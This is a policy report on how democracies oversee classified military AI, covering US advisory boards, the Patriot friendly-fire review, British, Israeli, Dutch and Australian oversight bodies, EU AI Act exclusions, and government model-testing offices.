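In December 2026, the debate turned to research that the Pentagon may not have funded. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA that their AI was making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). One fear was that China could steal the results.

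The NSA was considering sweeping restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Constantin's *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (2026) reported that these could include security clearances for researchers and early NSA access to their findings. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) instead described the restrictions as a directive already given to companies that would also cut off academics' access to AI tools for this work. It noted that the NSA's legal authority was unclear.

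Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, make a broader case for secrecy. They suggest that Congress could let agencies classify dangerous AI research, much as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear research. In their best example, from 1940, before the government imposed nuclear secrecy, American physicists withheld a finding that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

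The comparison is weaker for a study of an aerial-image classifier, because a foreign army can download the same public images and repeat the test. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, adds that limits on finding flaws could leave Americans more exposed. He prefers responsible disclosure, in which researchers normally tell the people who can fix a flaw before publishing it.

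The First Amendment is a serious obstacle to these controls. Mark and Scher favor classifying dangerous research, but say that doing so would be a "classic prior restraint", a government ban on speech before it happens. Courts presume such restraints unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

The government has occasionally met a similar standard. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case months later, after other publications had printed similar information.

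The mathematician Daniel Bernstein had more success in the 1990s, when he challenged export rules that required a license to publish his encryption software. A federal judge held that the software's source code was protected speech. An appeals panel agreed, but the appeals court withdrew that decision for a rehearing and the government loosened its rules, so the case set no binding precedent.

Courts would almost certainly reject an attempt to ban a paper showing that a public classifier confuses buses with launchers. A list of the conditions in which Maven was failing during a war would be a harder case. But most people who could write that list would have signed a contract or nondisclosure agreement to get the data, and courts have been much more willing to enforce those agreements than to silence someone who never signed one.

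## How independent are the Pentagon's cleared advisers?

Some outside scientists, executives and retired officers hold clearances to advise the Pentagon on technical problems. They could lawfully read error rates that a university researcher may not publish. But Pentagon officials usually choose the advisers, set the question and decide how much of the answer to release. Most of the advisers' published work on AI concerns policy, such as which ethical principles to adopt. They have seldom published studies of how systems in use fail, and the best example, from 2005, concerns a missile battery.

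### The rules for advisory boards

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs most of these boards. Under the United States Code's *Advisory committee procedures* (2022), a board must announce its meetings, open them to the public, keep detailed minutes and let people inspect its papers, except for anything FOIA exempts. The head of the agency may close all or part of a meeting to protect secrets, but must give the reasons in writing. A board that meets in private must report on its activities at least once a year.

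The act gives the agency a lot of control over meetings. A federal official must approve each meeting and, for most boards, its agenda. An official must also attend, and can adjourn the meeting if they think doing so is in the public interest.

The Pentagon's main technical board is now the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board (STIB), which it created in early 2026 by merging two older boards. According to the Department of War's *Charter* (2026), the board works on "specific, written tasks" from the defense secretary, the deputy secretary or the under secretary for research and engineering, so it can't investigate the Minab strike on its own initiative. Under the Department of War's *Membership Balance Plan* (2026), the under secretary reviews candidates with the secretary's White House liaison, and only the secretary or deputy secretary can appoint them. Members serve terms of one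 to four years, but their appointments need renewal every year.

Subcommittees are not allowed to report directly to the Pentagon. If one found that a target detector was wrong 30% of the time in cities, it would have to report this to the full board, which expects to meet about four times a year.

### The Patriot review

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defense system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Patriot's software had classified the planes as incoming missiles, and its crews had very little time to decide whether the classification was correct.

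The Defense Science Board, which had advised the Pentagon since 1956, set up a task force that examined Patriot's performance from August 2003 to June 2004. The full report is classified. In January 2005, the Defense Science Board (2005) released a summary with three pages of text, which identifies three main problems:

- The electronic system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones, called Mode IV, "performed very poorly". It had also done badly in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
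- Air-defense systems did not share enough information, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot worked largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, but Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles in a war with about 41,000 coalition flights.

The task force recommended giving operators more control. It also called Patriot's missile defense a substantial success, because eight of the nine engagements had clearly worked and the ninth probably had.

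The summary says that even "very-low-probability failures" could cause friendly fire when Patriot might observe friendly aircraft millions of times. A public report from the U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives a rate that looks much worse, with friendly fire making up 18% of engagements. Both can be right, because Patriot hardly ever fired at the friendly aircraft it observed, but it engaged only 11 targets, of which nine were missiles and two were friendly aircraft. The board's summary includes these counts but doesn't calculate the percentage.

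The summary also leaves out how often Mode IV failed, which software rules misclassified the planes and how long the crews had to decide. An enemy could have used some of this, for example to make a missile look like a friendly aircraft. But Britain's own investigation of the Tornado's loss, published in May 2004, had already explained that Patriot used very broad criteria to recognize missiles that home in on radars, and that the Tornado's flight path met those criteria.

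The task force had close ties to the military and its suppliers. Its ten members included employees of General Dynamics and the contractor SAIC, though none from Raytheon, which makes Patriot. The Army office responsible for Patriot supplied the government adviser, Mike Eison, who gave five of the seven briefings at the first meeting. The task force later heard from the Army's inspector general, Air Force investigators and the independent Center for Naval Analyses. Despite these ties, the summary of its report is bluntly critical, but outsiders can't check whether the summary fairly reflects the classified report.

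The task force also could not make anyone act on its advice. It said the military had to fix Mode IV, but the Pentagon's deadline for moving to the replacement was 2020.

A review like this could help explain Minab, but there is no public sign that anyone has asked an advisory board for one.

### What the advisers have said about AI

Four bodies have done the best-known advisory work on military AI: the Defense Science Board; JASON, a group of about 70 scholars who study technical questions for the government; the Defense Innovation Board, which brought technology executives and academics to the Pentagon; and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which EPIC sued.

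| Body | Who chose its members | Work on AI | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| JASON | Existing members | A study of AI research, 2017 | The report |
| Defense Science Board | Pentagon officials | A task force on generative AI, ordered in 2023 | The assignment, but apparently no report |
| Defense Innovation Board | Pentagon officials | Ethical principles, 2019 | The principles, supporting papers and minutes |
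| National Security Commission on AI | Mostly members of Congress | National policy, 2018–2021 | A long final report, plus records released during EPIC's lawsuit |

JASON published its study in January 2017, three months before the Pentagon began Project Maven. According to FAS, JASON warned that AI research had "not systematically addressed" matters such as reliability, fragility and "attackability". It was also unclear whether engineers could validate the new systems with their usual methods, which JASON considered a serious problem for lethal uses. The warning looks sensible in light of Maven's early failures. But JASON reviewed a field of research, so its study could not show how often a particular detector was wrong.

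The Department of Defense's *Terms of Reference* (2023) let the Defense Science Board's task force on generative AI receive material up to Top Secret, including compartmented intelligence. But it barred members from the Pentagon's networks, so they would have had to rely on documents, briefings and demonstrations instead of testing a model themselves. Two of the five topics the document listed concerned vulnerabilities and harm, and the other three concerned adopting AI or using it to speed up the Pentagon's work.

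#### The 2019 principles

The Defense Innovation Board spent 15 months writing its AI principles. According to *AI Principles*, the board consulted more than 100 experts, received almost 200 pages of public comments and tested its ideas in a classified session against intelligence about possible military uses of AI. It presented the principles at a public meeting at Georgetown University on October 31, 2019.

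The Pentagon adopted all five of the board's principles in February 2020 but changed the wording. The board had said that people should remain responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems as well as their development and use. *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* omits outcomes. The Pentagon also promised to "minimize" unintended bias rather than "avoid" bias that would harm people, as the board had wanted, and dropped the specific reference to escalatory behavior from the principle on shutting systems down.

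Some of the changes are defensible. Nobody can remove all bias from a system, and the Pentagon's "will" is firmer than the board's "should". Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, attributed most of the differences to lawyers, according to Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020). Both versions are public, a benefit of the advisory committee rules, so anyone can judge the changes. But publishing the principles did not show whether any system met them, and GAO's survey later found that some systems had no matching requirements.

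#### The AI commission

Congress gave the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence more independence from the Pentagon. The defense secretary chose only two of its 15 members, and members of Congress chose 12. Even so, the commission relied on civilian and military staff lent by the agencies it was advising, according to its *Final Report*.

The commission's main conclusion was that the government should adopt AI quickly. In a final report of more than 700 pages, it warned that the Pentagon could otherwise lose the next big war, according to FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast*. Several commissioners came from companies that could profit from this advice, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

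Eric Schmidt chaired both the commission and, until 2020, the Defense Innovation Board. He was also executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent, for part of his time at the board, as Ferdinando noted in *Defense Innovation Board Approves Recommendations at Quarterly Meeting*. He was chairing both the board and Alphabet when Google began working on Project Maven in 2017. That left the board poorly placed to judge whether Maven was any good, though it doesn't show that Schmidt gave bad advice or helped Google win the work.

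### How JASON nearly lost its sponsor

JASON's members choose their own colleagues, so a sponsor can't replace members it dislikes, but it can stop funding the group. In 2002, the Pentagon research agency DARPA ended its sponsorship after JASON refused to admit people DARPA had picked, and another Pentagon office took over.

Aftergood (2019) explains in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* that the nonprofit MITRE ran JASON under a five-year Pentagon contract, and that other agencies commissioned studies by adding orders to that contract. On March 28, 2019, three days before the contract expired, the Pentagon canceled plans for a new one. It offered to pay for a single study instead, which would have left other agencies without a way to order their own.

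A Pentagon spokeswoman told Gizmodo that the research office now needed only one study. No evidence has emerged that officials were punishing JASON for a particular finding. The nuclear weapons agency stepped in with a contract lasting until January 2020, according to Defense News' *Nuclear weapons agency moves to save Jason advisory group* (2019). Congress then told the Pentagon to restore a similar arrangement (FAS, 2019).

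JASON survived because it had other customers and supporters in Congress. Its contract with MITRE came up again in 2026. According to HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, the contract was due to expire on August 27, and the Pentagon was looking for an organization to manage the group. No award appears to have been reported.

JASON's independence also doesn't guarantee that the public will see its work. Many of its studies are classified. Aftergood writes that the Agriculture Department once refused to release even an unclassified report on estimating crop production because it considered the report part of its internal deliberations.

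### The dismissals and the merger

In March 2025, the Pentagon began a 45-day review of its advisory committees and paused most of their work. It asked each committee's sponsor to explain in one page the value of the committee's advice and how it fit the president's goals. On April 23, Hegseth ended the service of all members of the committees under review (Department of Defense, *Concluding Service of DoD Advisory Committee Members*, 2025). He said the department needed "fresh thinking". *Pentagon orders sweeping cuts of DOD advisory group members* (Maher, 2025) reports that the order did not cover committees whose members the president or Congress appoints.

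Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had also removed hundreds of advisers in early 2021, after the first Trump administration filled some boards with political allies in its last weeks.

In January 2026, Hegseth merged the Defense Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board into the Science, Technology and Innovation Board (STIB). The Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026) attributes delays to "indecisive overlapping groups." The two boards' work did overlap, since both had advised on AI. But Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026) reports that the administration was cutting research funding at the same time.

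The new board can have up to 40 members, and its website names 18. Milan Nikolich is the chairman, and the other members include two former DARPA directors, Victoria Coleman and Steven Walker, and a former head of Army acquisition, Bruce Jette. They have the expertise to examine Maven, but several have spent years running the kind of program they might be asked to judge.

The board advises on science, technology, manufacturing and how the Pentagon buys things. Its charter bars it from advising on individual procurements, a rule meant to keep members out of contracting decisions. An official who wanted to avoid a review of Maven could cite this rule, but a study of how the system performed in a war would not necessarily break it.

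### Candor, access and control

The strongest argument for these boards is that officials will tell a closed meeting things they would not say in public. The Patriot program office briefed the task force, which also heard from the companies that built the equipment, on its own friendly-fire incidents. An outsider relying on FOIA would probably have waited years for the same material.

Advisers have industry ties partly because the Pentagon needs expertise, and people who understand military radar have often worked for the companies that build it. Ethics law bars advisers from working on particular matters, such as a contract, that would affect their finances. It does much less to restrict general advice to buy more AI, which could benefit all of the advisers' employers at once.

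The power to dismiss advisers is harder to defend, although every administration wants people it trusts. Board members are unpaid, so losing a seat costs them little money, but losing a clearance could end a consultant's career. The memo that began the 2025 review also ordered officials to revoke the clearances of everyone on the Pentagon's diversity advisory committee. There is no direct evidence that such threats have led a board to soften a report on AI, but annual renewals give members an obvious reason to be careful.

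Control over what the boards study probably matters most. Someone may eventually leak or declassify a harsh report, but there is nothing to release if nobody orders a study of Maven's failures. Congress can partly solve this by raising the question itself. The STIB scheduled closed three-day meetings for May, June and July 2026 on whether to give a Pacific missile range a special status. The Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) traces the subject to section 245 of the defense act for fiscal 2025. It also says the public could not attend any of the May meeting because secret and unclassified material were too "intertwined" to discuss separately. Congress could write a similar provision about Maven and require a public summary at least as informative as the one on Patriot.

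## How do other countries oversee secret military AI?

The Netherlands has an independent intelligence review committee that chooses its own subjects, searches the military intelligence service's files and publishes what it finds. None of the Pentagon's advisory boards has these powers. But the committee has no authority to examine an air strike. Oversight in Britain, Israel and Australia also has gaps, though different ones.

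| Country | Which legislators see secrets | Expert body with access | What it can publish | Does AI law cover the military? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | An intelligence committee, and others when ministers agree | Auditors and a surveillance watchdog, but none for military AI | Reports, after checks for secrets | No general AI law |
| Israel | Closed subcommittees of the Knesset, its parliament | The State Comptroller | Audits, unless a Knesset subcommittee keeps parts secret | No general AI law |
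| Netherlands | A committee of party leaders, for intelligence | The review committee, for intelligence only | Reports, with secret annexes | The EU's AI Act excludes military systems |
| Australia | An intelligence committee, but not on particular operations | Two inspectors-general | Reports, with secrets removed | No general AI law, and the government's AI policy exempts Defence |

None of these bodies appears to have published the error rate of a targeting system in use.

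### Britain's committees

In Britain, neither of the two relevant committees fully oversees military AI. The House of Commons Defence Committee scrutinizes the Ministry of Defence, including its combat operations, but ministers decide which secrets it may see. In Hansard's *Security Update* (2025), Meg Hillier, a senior Labour MP, said that members usually view such material in a reading room or hear witnesses in private. Two months later, in Hansard's *Official Secrets Act and Espionage Debate* (2025), she said that some matters were too sensitive for any existing Commons committee. The Defence Committee has studied military AI, but its report, published by the UK Parliament, focuses on whether the country can develop and deploy it.

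Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) regularly sees highly classified material. The prime minister nominates its nine members from both houses of Parliament after consulting the leader of the opposition. The committee oversees the spy agencies, the Ministry of Defence's intelligence branch and the National Cyber Force, which carries out offensive hacking. If the army built a targeting tool on the intelligence branch's databases, the ISC could examine the databases but might have no authority over the tool, and an investigation of a strike like the one on Minab would need to examine both.

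The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) explains how the committee's reports are redacted before publication. The agencies request redactions and must show what harm publication would do. If the committee refuses a request and an agency still expects serious damage, the agency's head must argue the case in person. The prime minister then reviews the report and can require the committee to remove anything that would prejudice the agencies' work. Three asterisks mark each cut, so readers can see where text is missing.

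The prime minister can also delay a report. According to the Institute for Government, the ISC's 2019 report on Russian influence was delayed until after that December's election, apparently because of its conclusions rather than any secrets in it. A new committee published it in July 2020.

Some oversight reports are never published. The ISC began an inquiry into the agencies' use of cloud computing in May 2021, which is relevant to AI because large models on classified networks run in such clouds. Starmer (2026) told Parliament in a three-sentence statement, *Intelligence and Security Committee*, that he had received a closed report in January 2026 and that the government had sent a closed reply in March.

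The committee is also short of staff. Its office went from about 15 posts in 2013 to nine in 2024–25, while annual spending by the organizations the committee oversees grew by £3 billion. The Cabinet Office, parts of which the ISC oversees, employs the staff and sets the budget. The committee says these problems and its outdated remit sometimes left it unable to do its job. In May 2025 officials confirmed in writing that it could have 15 more posts.

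Access also depends on ministers telling the ISC that there is something to examine. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence leaked the details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. A court order kept the leak secret from September 2023 until July 2025, and ministers did not tell the committee, although they could lawfully have done so.

Britain's newest plan for oversight would be even more secretive. In June 2026 the UK Government's *Parliamentary scrutiny of the Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2026) announced a Commons committee to examine spending on nuclear weapons. According to a letter from the UK Government (2026), the prime minister would appoint the committee's members, and it would meet only in private and report its findings only to him and the defence secretary. The public would get an annual summary of its work, agreed with the government. The idea came from the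 Commons Public Accounts Committee. According to the accountants' institute ICAEW, that committee pointed to a Norwegian committee that receives reports on classified defence spending. A committee on this model could tell ministers that a targeting system was unreliable, but voters would not be told.

### What the Lords asked for

A special committee of the House of Lords, Britain's upper chamber, published an inquiry into AI weapons in December 2023. Its main conclusions, in UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*, included a larger role for Parliament in decisions on autonomous weapons. It also warned that "arguments of secrecy must not be used to sidestep accountability". The Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) gave ground on some points:

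- **Spending.** The committee wanted annual figures for military AI. The ministry said it could not easily separate AI from the cost of the larger systems that contain it, but that it was looking for a way to give a better picture.
- **Legal reviews of weapons.** The committee asked the ministry to demonstrate to Parliament that its reviews could handle software that keeps learning after deployment. The ministry described the process in general terms and said it would review a system again after a material change.
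- **Outside advice.** The committee wanted the terms, membership and minutes of the ministry's AI ethics panel. The ministry promised to publish them.
- **Definitions.** The committee proposed definitions of fully and partially autonomous weapons. The ministry refused to adopt any, because campaigners might use them as the basis for a ban.

The ministry promised to share "suitable information" about classified programs through "appropriate mechanisms", which left the ministry to decide what was suitable. It had also given the committee closed briefings, so the Lords may have learned more than they could publish.

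The Ministry of Defence's internal rules, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936), published in November 2024, require an ethical risk rating for every use of AI. The riskiest cases go to the department's second most senior civil servant or, in exceptional cases, to ministers, while the least risky stay with the organization that wants the system. Staff must stop using a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds until someone at the right level has reviewed it. These rules are firmer than a list of principles, but everyone who rates and approves the systems works for the ministry. According to the rules, the evidence will assure ministers "and thereby" Parliament. The second part of the rules, a risk-assessment toolkit, is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a guide produced with the ministry's research laboratory.

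The first annual report on the rules, the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), lists 17 defence organizations that have each appointed a senior officer for responsible AI. It assesses how mature their management is and reports skills shortages and a need for more support staff. An MP could use it to ask about training, but not about a detector's errors, such as how often it mistakes a bus for a missile launcher.

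British MPs who ask about particular systems get general answers. When one asked in February 2026 which projects involved Palantir, the defence minister Pollard (2026) replied that the ministry did not routinely publish a list of projects using specific software. In *Defence*, Pollard (2026) answered a question that month about AI in targeting by saying that its use required "context-appropriate" human involvement.

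Britain's Freedom of Information Act has an absolute exemption for information that comes from or relates to the spy agencies or special forces. For most other defence information, officials must weigh the harm of release against the public interest. A British requester could therefore argue, for example, that voters need to know whether a targeting tool met its minimum standard. The American exemption for classified information does not allow this kind of argument, and it would fail in Britain too if the test data had come from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

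### Israel

The Knesset's Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee does its most sensitive work in closed subcommittees, where members hear from generals and intelligence chiefs. The discussions are secret, so outsiders do not know whether any member has asked about the accuracy of Lavender or the Gospel.

Israel's State Comptroller, whom the Knesset elects for a single seven-year term, has wider powers than most national auditors. The office can audit the army and the intelligence services, examining whether they acted lawfully and sensibly as well as how they spent money. A Knesset subcommittee can keep parts of an audit secret to protect security or foreign relations. In principle this is better than the British arrangement, because legislators rather than the head of the government decide what to withhold, although the governing coalition normally has a majority among them. The courts can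 also interrupt an audit before it is published, as the High Court did at the end of 2025 when it temporarily froze parts of the office's audit of the failures around the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023.

Israel also censors the press. Journalists must submit articles on many security subjects to a military censor before publication. Under a 1989 Supreme Court ruling, the censor is supposed to intervene only when an article would almost certainly do real harm to security. In 2024 the censor banned 1,635 articles and cut parts of 6,265 others, a total of more than 21 a day, according to official figures that +972 Magazine obtained. Outlets may not tell readers that the censor changed an article, whereas the ISC's reports mark redactions with asterisks.

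Still, the fullest accounts of any country's AI targeting appeared under Israel's system. Censorship limits what journalists can print, but it does not stop officers from talking to them, and the six sources who described Lavender told the public more than the Knesset's subcommittees have.

### The Netherlands and Australia

The Dutch review committee, CTIVD, oversees both the civilian and the military intelligence services. It can search their systems directly, and their staff must cooperate with it. It writes a public report and puts secret material in an annex for ministers and the parliamentary committee of party leaders. A review it published in 2022 found inadequate safeguards for the commercial software both services used to search open sources, including large collections of personal data. Since July 2024, a temporary law has let it order the services to stop some cyber operations.

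CTIVD can review only what the intelligence law covers, so it could examine how the military intelligence service built a database of targets but not how a pilot came to bomb one. In June 2015 a Dutch F-16 struck a bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosion devastated the neighborhood and killed at least 70 people, many of them civilians. The defence minister learned within weeks that civilians had probably died, but the ministry did not publicly accept responsibility until 2019, after Dutch journalists had identified the strike. A special commission reported in January 2025. Two months later the ministry found video of the strike that it had thought was lost.

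Australia's intelligence watchdog, the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, can enter agencies' premises, demand documents and question people under oath. It covers the defence department's signals, mapping and analysis agencies, whose intelligence might be used in a targeting system. A separate inspector-general investigates the armed forces. In 2020 that office published a redacted report citing credible information that Australian special forces had unlawfully killed 39 people in Afghanistan. The inquiry took four years, but it shows that a military inspector can publish damaging findings without exposing current operations.

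The Australian parliament's intelligence committee reviews the intelligence agencies' spending and administration, but the law bars it from reviewing particular operations, past, present or planned. The committee could ask what the signals agency spent on AI, but not whether the software failed in a given operation. The government introduced bills in 2024 and 2025 for a joint committee on defence that could receive classified information.

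### Where European AI law stops

The EU's AI Act is the strictest broad AI law that applies to any of these countries, but Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private company. The EU had little choice about part of this exclusion, because its founding treaty leaves national security to the member states. The act does not stop the Dutch parliament from writing its own rules for these systems.

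Suppose a company sells software that finds people and vehicles in drone video. The EU's AI Act does not apply if an army uses the software only to look for enemy fighters, but it does if border police buy it to find people crossing a frontier. The act treats that use as high-risk, so the company would have to test the software, tell the police how accurate it is and warn them of foreseeable conditions in which it could fail. If the army lends its copy to the police, even for a week, the act covers that use too.

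So the border police could have a legal right to be told the software's error rate, while soldiers using the same software do not. The public might not see the error rate in either case, because the EU's register puts high-risk systems for policing and border control in a section closed to the public. The military exclusion covers systems rather than companies, so a developer that sells a general-purpose model in Europe keeps its duties for that model even if an army is among its customers.

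The Council of Europe's AI convention, which the EU, Britain and Israel signed in September 2024, has different exemptions. It does not cover national defence. Countries may also exempt activities that protect national security, on the understanding that these respect international law and democratic institutions. Critics could at least cite that condition if an intelligence service used the drone software at the border, but not if an army did.

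### What outsiders can learn about China and Russia

China and Russia have no comparable independent oversight, so most evidence about their military AI comes from advertising, procurement notices, research papers and the battlefield. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko et al., 2025) lists publicly documented systems with AI or unmanned capabilities. All four Russian systems are in use, while the three Chinese ones have only appeared in demonstrations. The difference may partly reflect the war in Ukraine, where anyone who recovers a crashed Russian drone can take it apart. Russia's Lancet drone reportedly uses AI to find the target it crashes into.

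China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its paperwork is more useful than battlefield evidence. In 2021 researchers at Georgetown University identified 343 AI contracts among about 66,000 Chinese military purchasing records from 2020. Chinese military researchers have also described ChatBIT, a chatbot they adapted from Meta's Llama. These sources show what the military wants to buy and what its scientists can build in a laboratory, but not whether commanders rely on the technology, how often it fails or what happens to an officer who reports a failure. Russian journalists who investigate such questions risk up to 15 years in prison under a 2022 law against "false information" about the armed forces.

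Democracies that disclose details of their military AI would not get matching disclosures in return, which is an argument for some secrecy. But it doesn't justify hiding a system's error rate from a committee whose members have security clearances.

### A 72-hour notice to parliament

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, October 2026) proposed that governments notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorizing any offensive cyber weapon that can act without a person approving each attack and that might affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would identify the targets and the foreseeable damage, and confirm that officials had reviewed who was responsible and whether the expected harm was proportionate. The committee could question the reviewers in private and then publish a redacted summary.

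Questioning the reviewers is the best part of the plan. An official can easily write that a review took place, but several reviewers would find it harder to give consistent answers about a review that nobody really did.

The main obstacle is that laws giving committees access to secrets often exclude current operations, as Australia's does. Malik and colleagues call France's exclusion the widest because it covers both ongoing operations and the instructions behind them, which would include the authorization itself. Germany's intelligence control panel doesn't oversee the armed forces' cyber units, though the Bundestag's defence committee, which the study did not score, can turn itself into a committee of inquiry. Malik and colleagues conclude that at most one of the six bodies they compared, the pair of American intelligence committees, could receive such a notice today, and then only for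 covert action.

Pessimism about oversight in Britain is probably excessive. The Justice and Security Act 2013 keeps Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) away from ongoing operations in most cases, but the prime minister may ask the committee to examine one, or an agency may volunteer the information. A willing government could therefore start notifying the ISC of such operations without changing the law, although an unwilling one could refuse.

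Malik and colleagues acknowledge that the executive could also avoid the duty to notify altogether. The 72-hour rule would apply only if officials formally found that the commander knew, or should have known, what kinds of acts the system would carry out, and they could avoid making that finding. Malik and colleagues propose attaching the duty to the authorization itself, so that it would apply with or without the finding. For the rest, they suggest Canada's law as a model. It lets a minister block a review of an ongoing activity if the review would harm national security, but the minister must give reasons and lift the block when the activity ends.

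That would close one loophole, but officials would still decide whether a weapon counted as autonomous, and they could keep it outside the rule by having a person press an "approve" button. The proposal would not have covered Maven at Minab, because people approved the targets and the weapon was a missile. A notice requirement would be harder to evade if it were triggered by a step officials can't avoid, such as connecting new targeting software to an operational network. But that would produce more notices than the ISC's small staff could read, so the requirement would have to be limited to major versions.

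There is little evidence that such a law would have helped. The study applies its idea to three cyber operations. It attributes two of them to Russia and China, where no independent committee would have received a notice. The third is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli sabotage of Iran's nuclear program. According to the study, no congressional committee was briefed beforehand, but a briefing on a covert operation would have been secret too.

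### Secrets that belong to an ally

Governments usually share secrets on the condition that the recipient doesn't pass them on without permission. Britain's Justice and Security Act 2013 lets ministers withhold foreign information even from Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee if the government that supplied it objects.

Breaking this rule carries real risks. In 2010 a British court ordered the publication of seven paragraphs about American treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the CIA had held in secret. The United States had warned that disclosure could affect intelligence sharing. Parliament responded with the 2013 act, which made it easier for the government to keep such material out of open court. An ally that expects a leak may send fewer warnings of terrorist attacks, and the public would not know which warnings had been withheld.

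AI makes the problem larger because allies now share data and software as well as reports. The Ministry of Defence said in 2024 that its data systems already supported joint work with the United States and Australia on using AI to interpret underwater sound. NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025. A Dutch legislator might ask how often that version mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones. The test results might belong to the United States, the design to Palantir and the operational records to NATO, so her government could need permission from all three even if it wanted to answer.

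She would also want to know what the Americans had learned from using it. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* cites a Bloomberg report that, since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies and for reasons to rule the target out. An ally could read about the function in the press but would need the Pentagon's unpublished investigation to judge whether the function fixes what went wrong.

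The Hawija strike shows the danger of relying on an ally's assurances. The 2025 commission found that the Dutch had depended heavily on American intelligence about the target and could do little to check it. The Dutch parliament could hold its ministers responsible for the bombing but could not summon the Americans who had supplied the intelligence.

National watchdogs can't easily fill gaps in oversight by working together. In 2018 the bodies that oversee intelligence in Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland complained that they could not discuss with each other the secrets their own services were exchanging. Each could examine only its own country's side of the exchange.

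Before buying or connecting a shared system, allies could agree that each country's cleared overseers count as part of the government receiving the information. Secrets would then stay within a group that the country owning them had already accepted, and an oversight committee would not need new permission to see each test report. A small country has the most leverage to ask for this before it signs the contract.

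## Could cleared outside evaluators do better?

No American body has everything it would need to judge a classified AI system and tell the public its verdict. GAO cannot declassify anything, officials choose what the Pentagon's advisory boards study, and a model's developer may never see the logs. One remedy would be a new body of cleared reviewers, meaning people from outside a program who hold the clearances and specific permissions needed to examine it. It would have to meet four tests:

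- **Access.** Reviewers can run the system and read its logs without asking the program office for each file.
- **Independence.** The people who use the system do not appoint the reviewers, fire them or choose their subjects.
- **Competence.** The staff can rerun a model and know which errors to look for.
- **Publication.** Reviewers can publish a conclusion over the program's objection, even if the evidence stays secret.

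### Government testing of new models

The government already tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department. The Trump administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using the president's preferred term for AI. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from its parent institute, NIST. Developers often give it models with the safeguards reduced or removed, and its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI support testing in classified environments.

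The center also leads an interagency task force called TRAINS. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists "conventional military capabilities" among the task force's subjects. The founding members included the Pentagon's AI office and the NSA, so some of the testers work for agencies that use military AI.

Most of this work is about how people could misuse a commercial model, for example to hack computers or make chemical weapons. The center's mandate, as described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, does not give it the right to see a military system's logs or assign it to measure how often Maven misidentifies a bus as a launcher. It also has the center lead "unclassified evaluations", so other agencies presumably lead the classified ones.

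The center has become less independent. Officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials cited in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move there. Supporters think that being closer to the president could bring the center more money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

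The center has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. NIST still posts the center's draft guidance and an item about a Chinese model, GLM-5.3.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump gave the NSA a large part in government testing of AI models through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order sets up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. In August, the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models,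 top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

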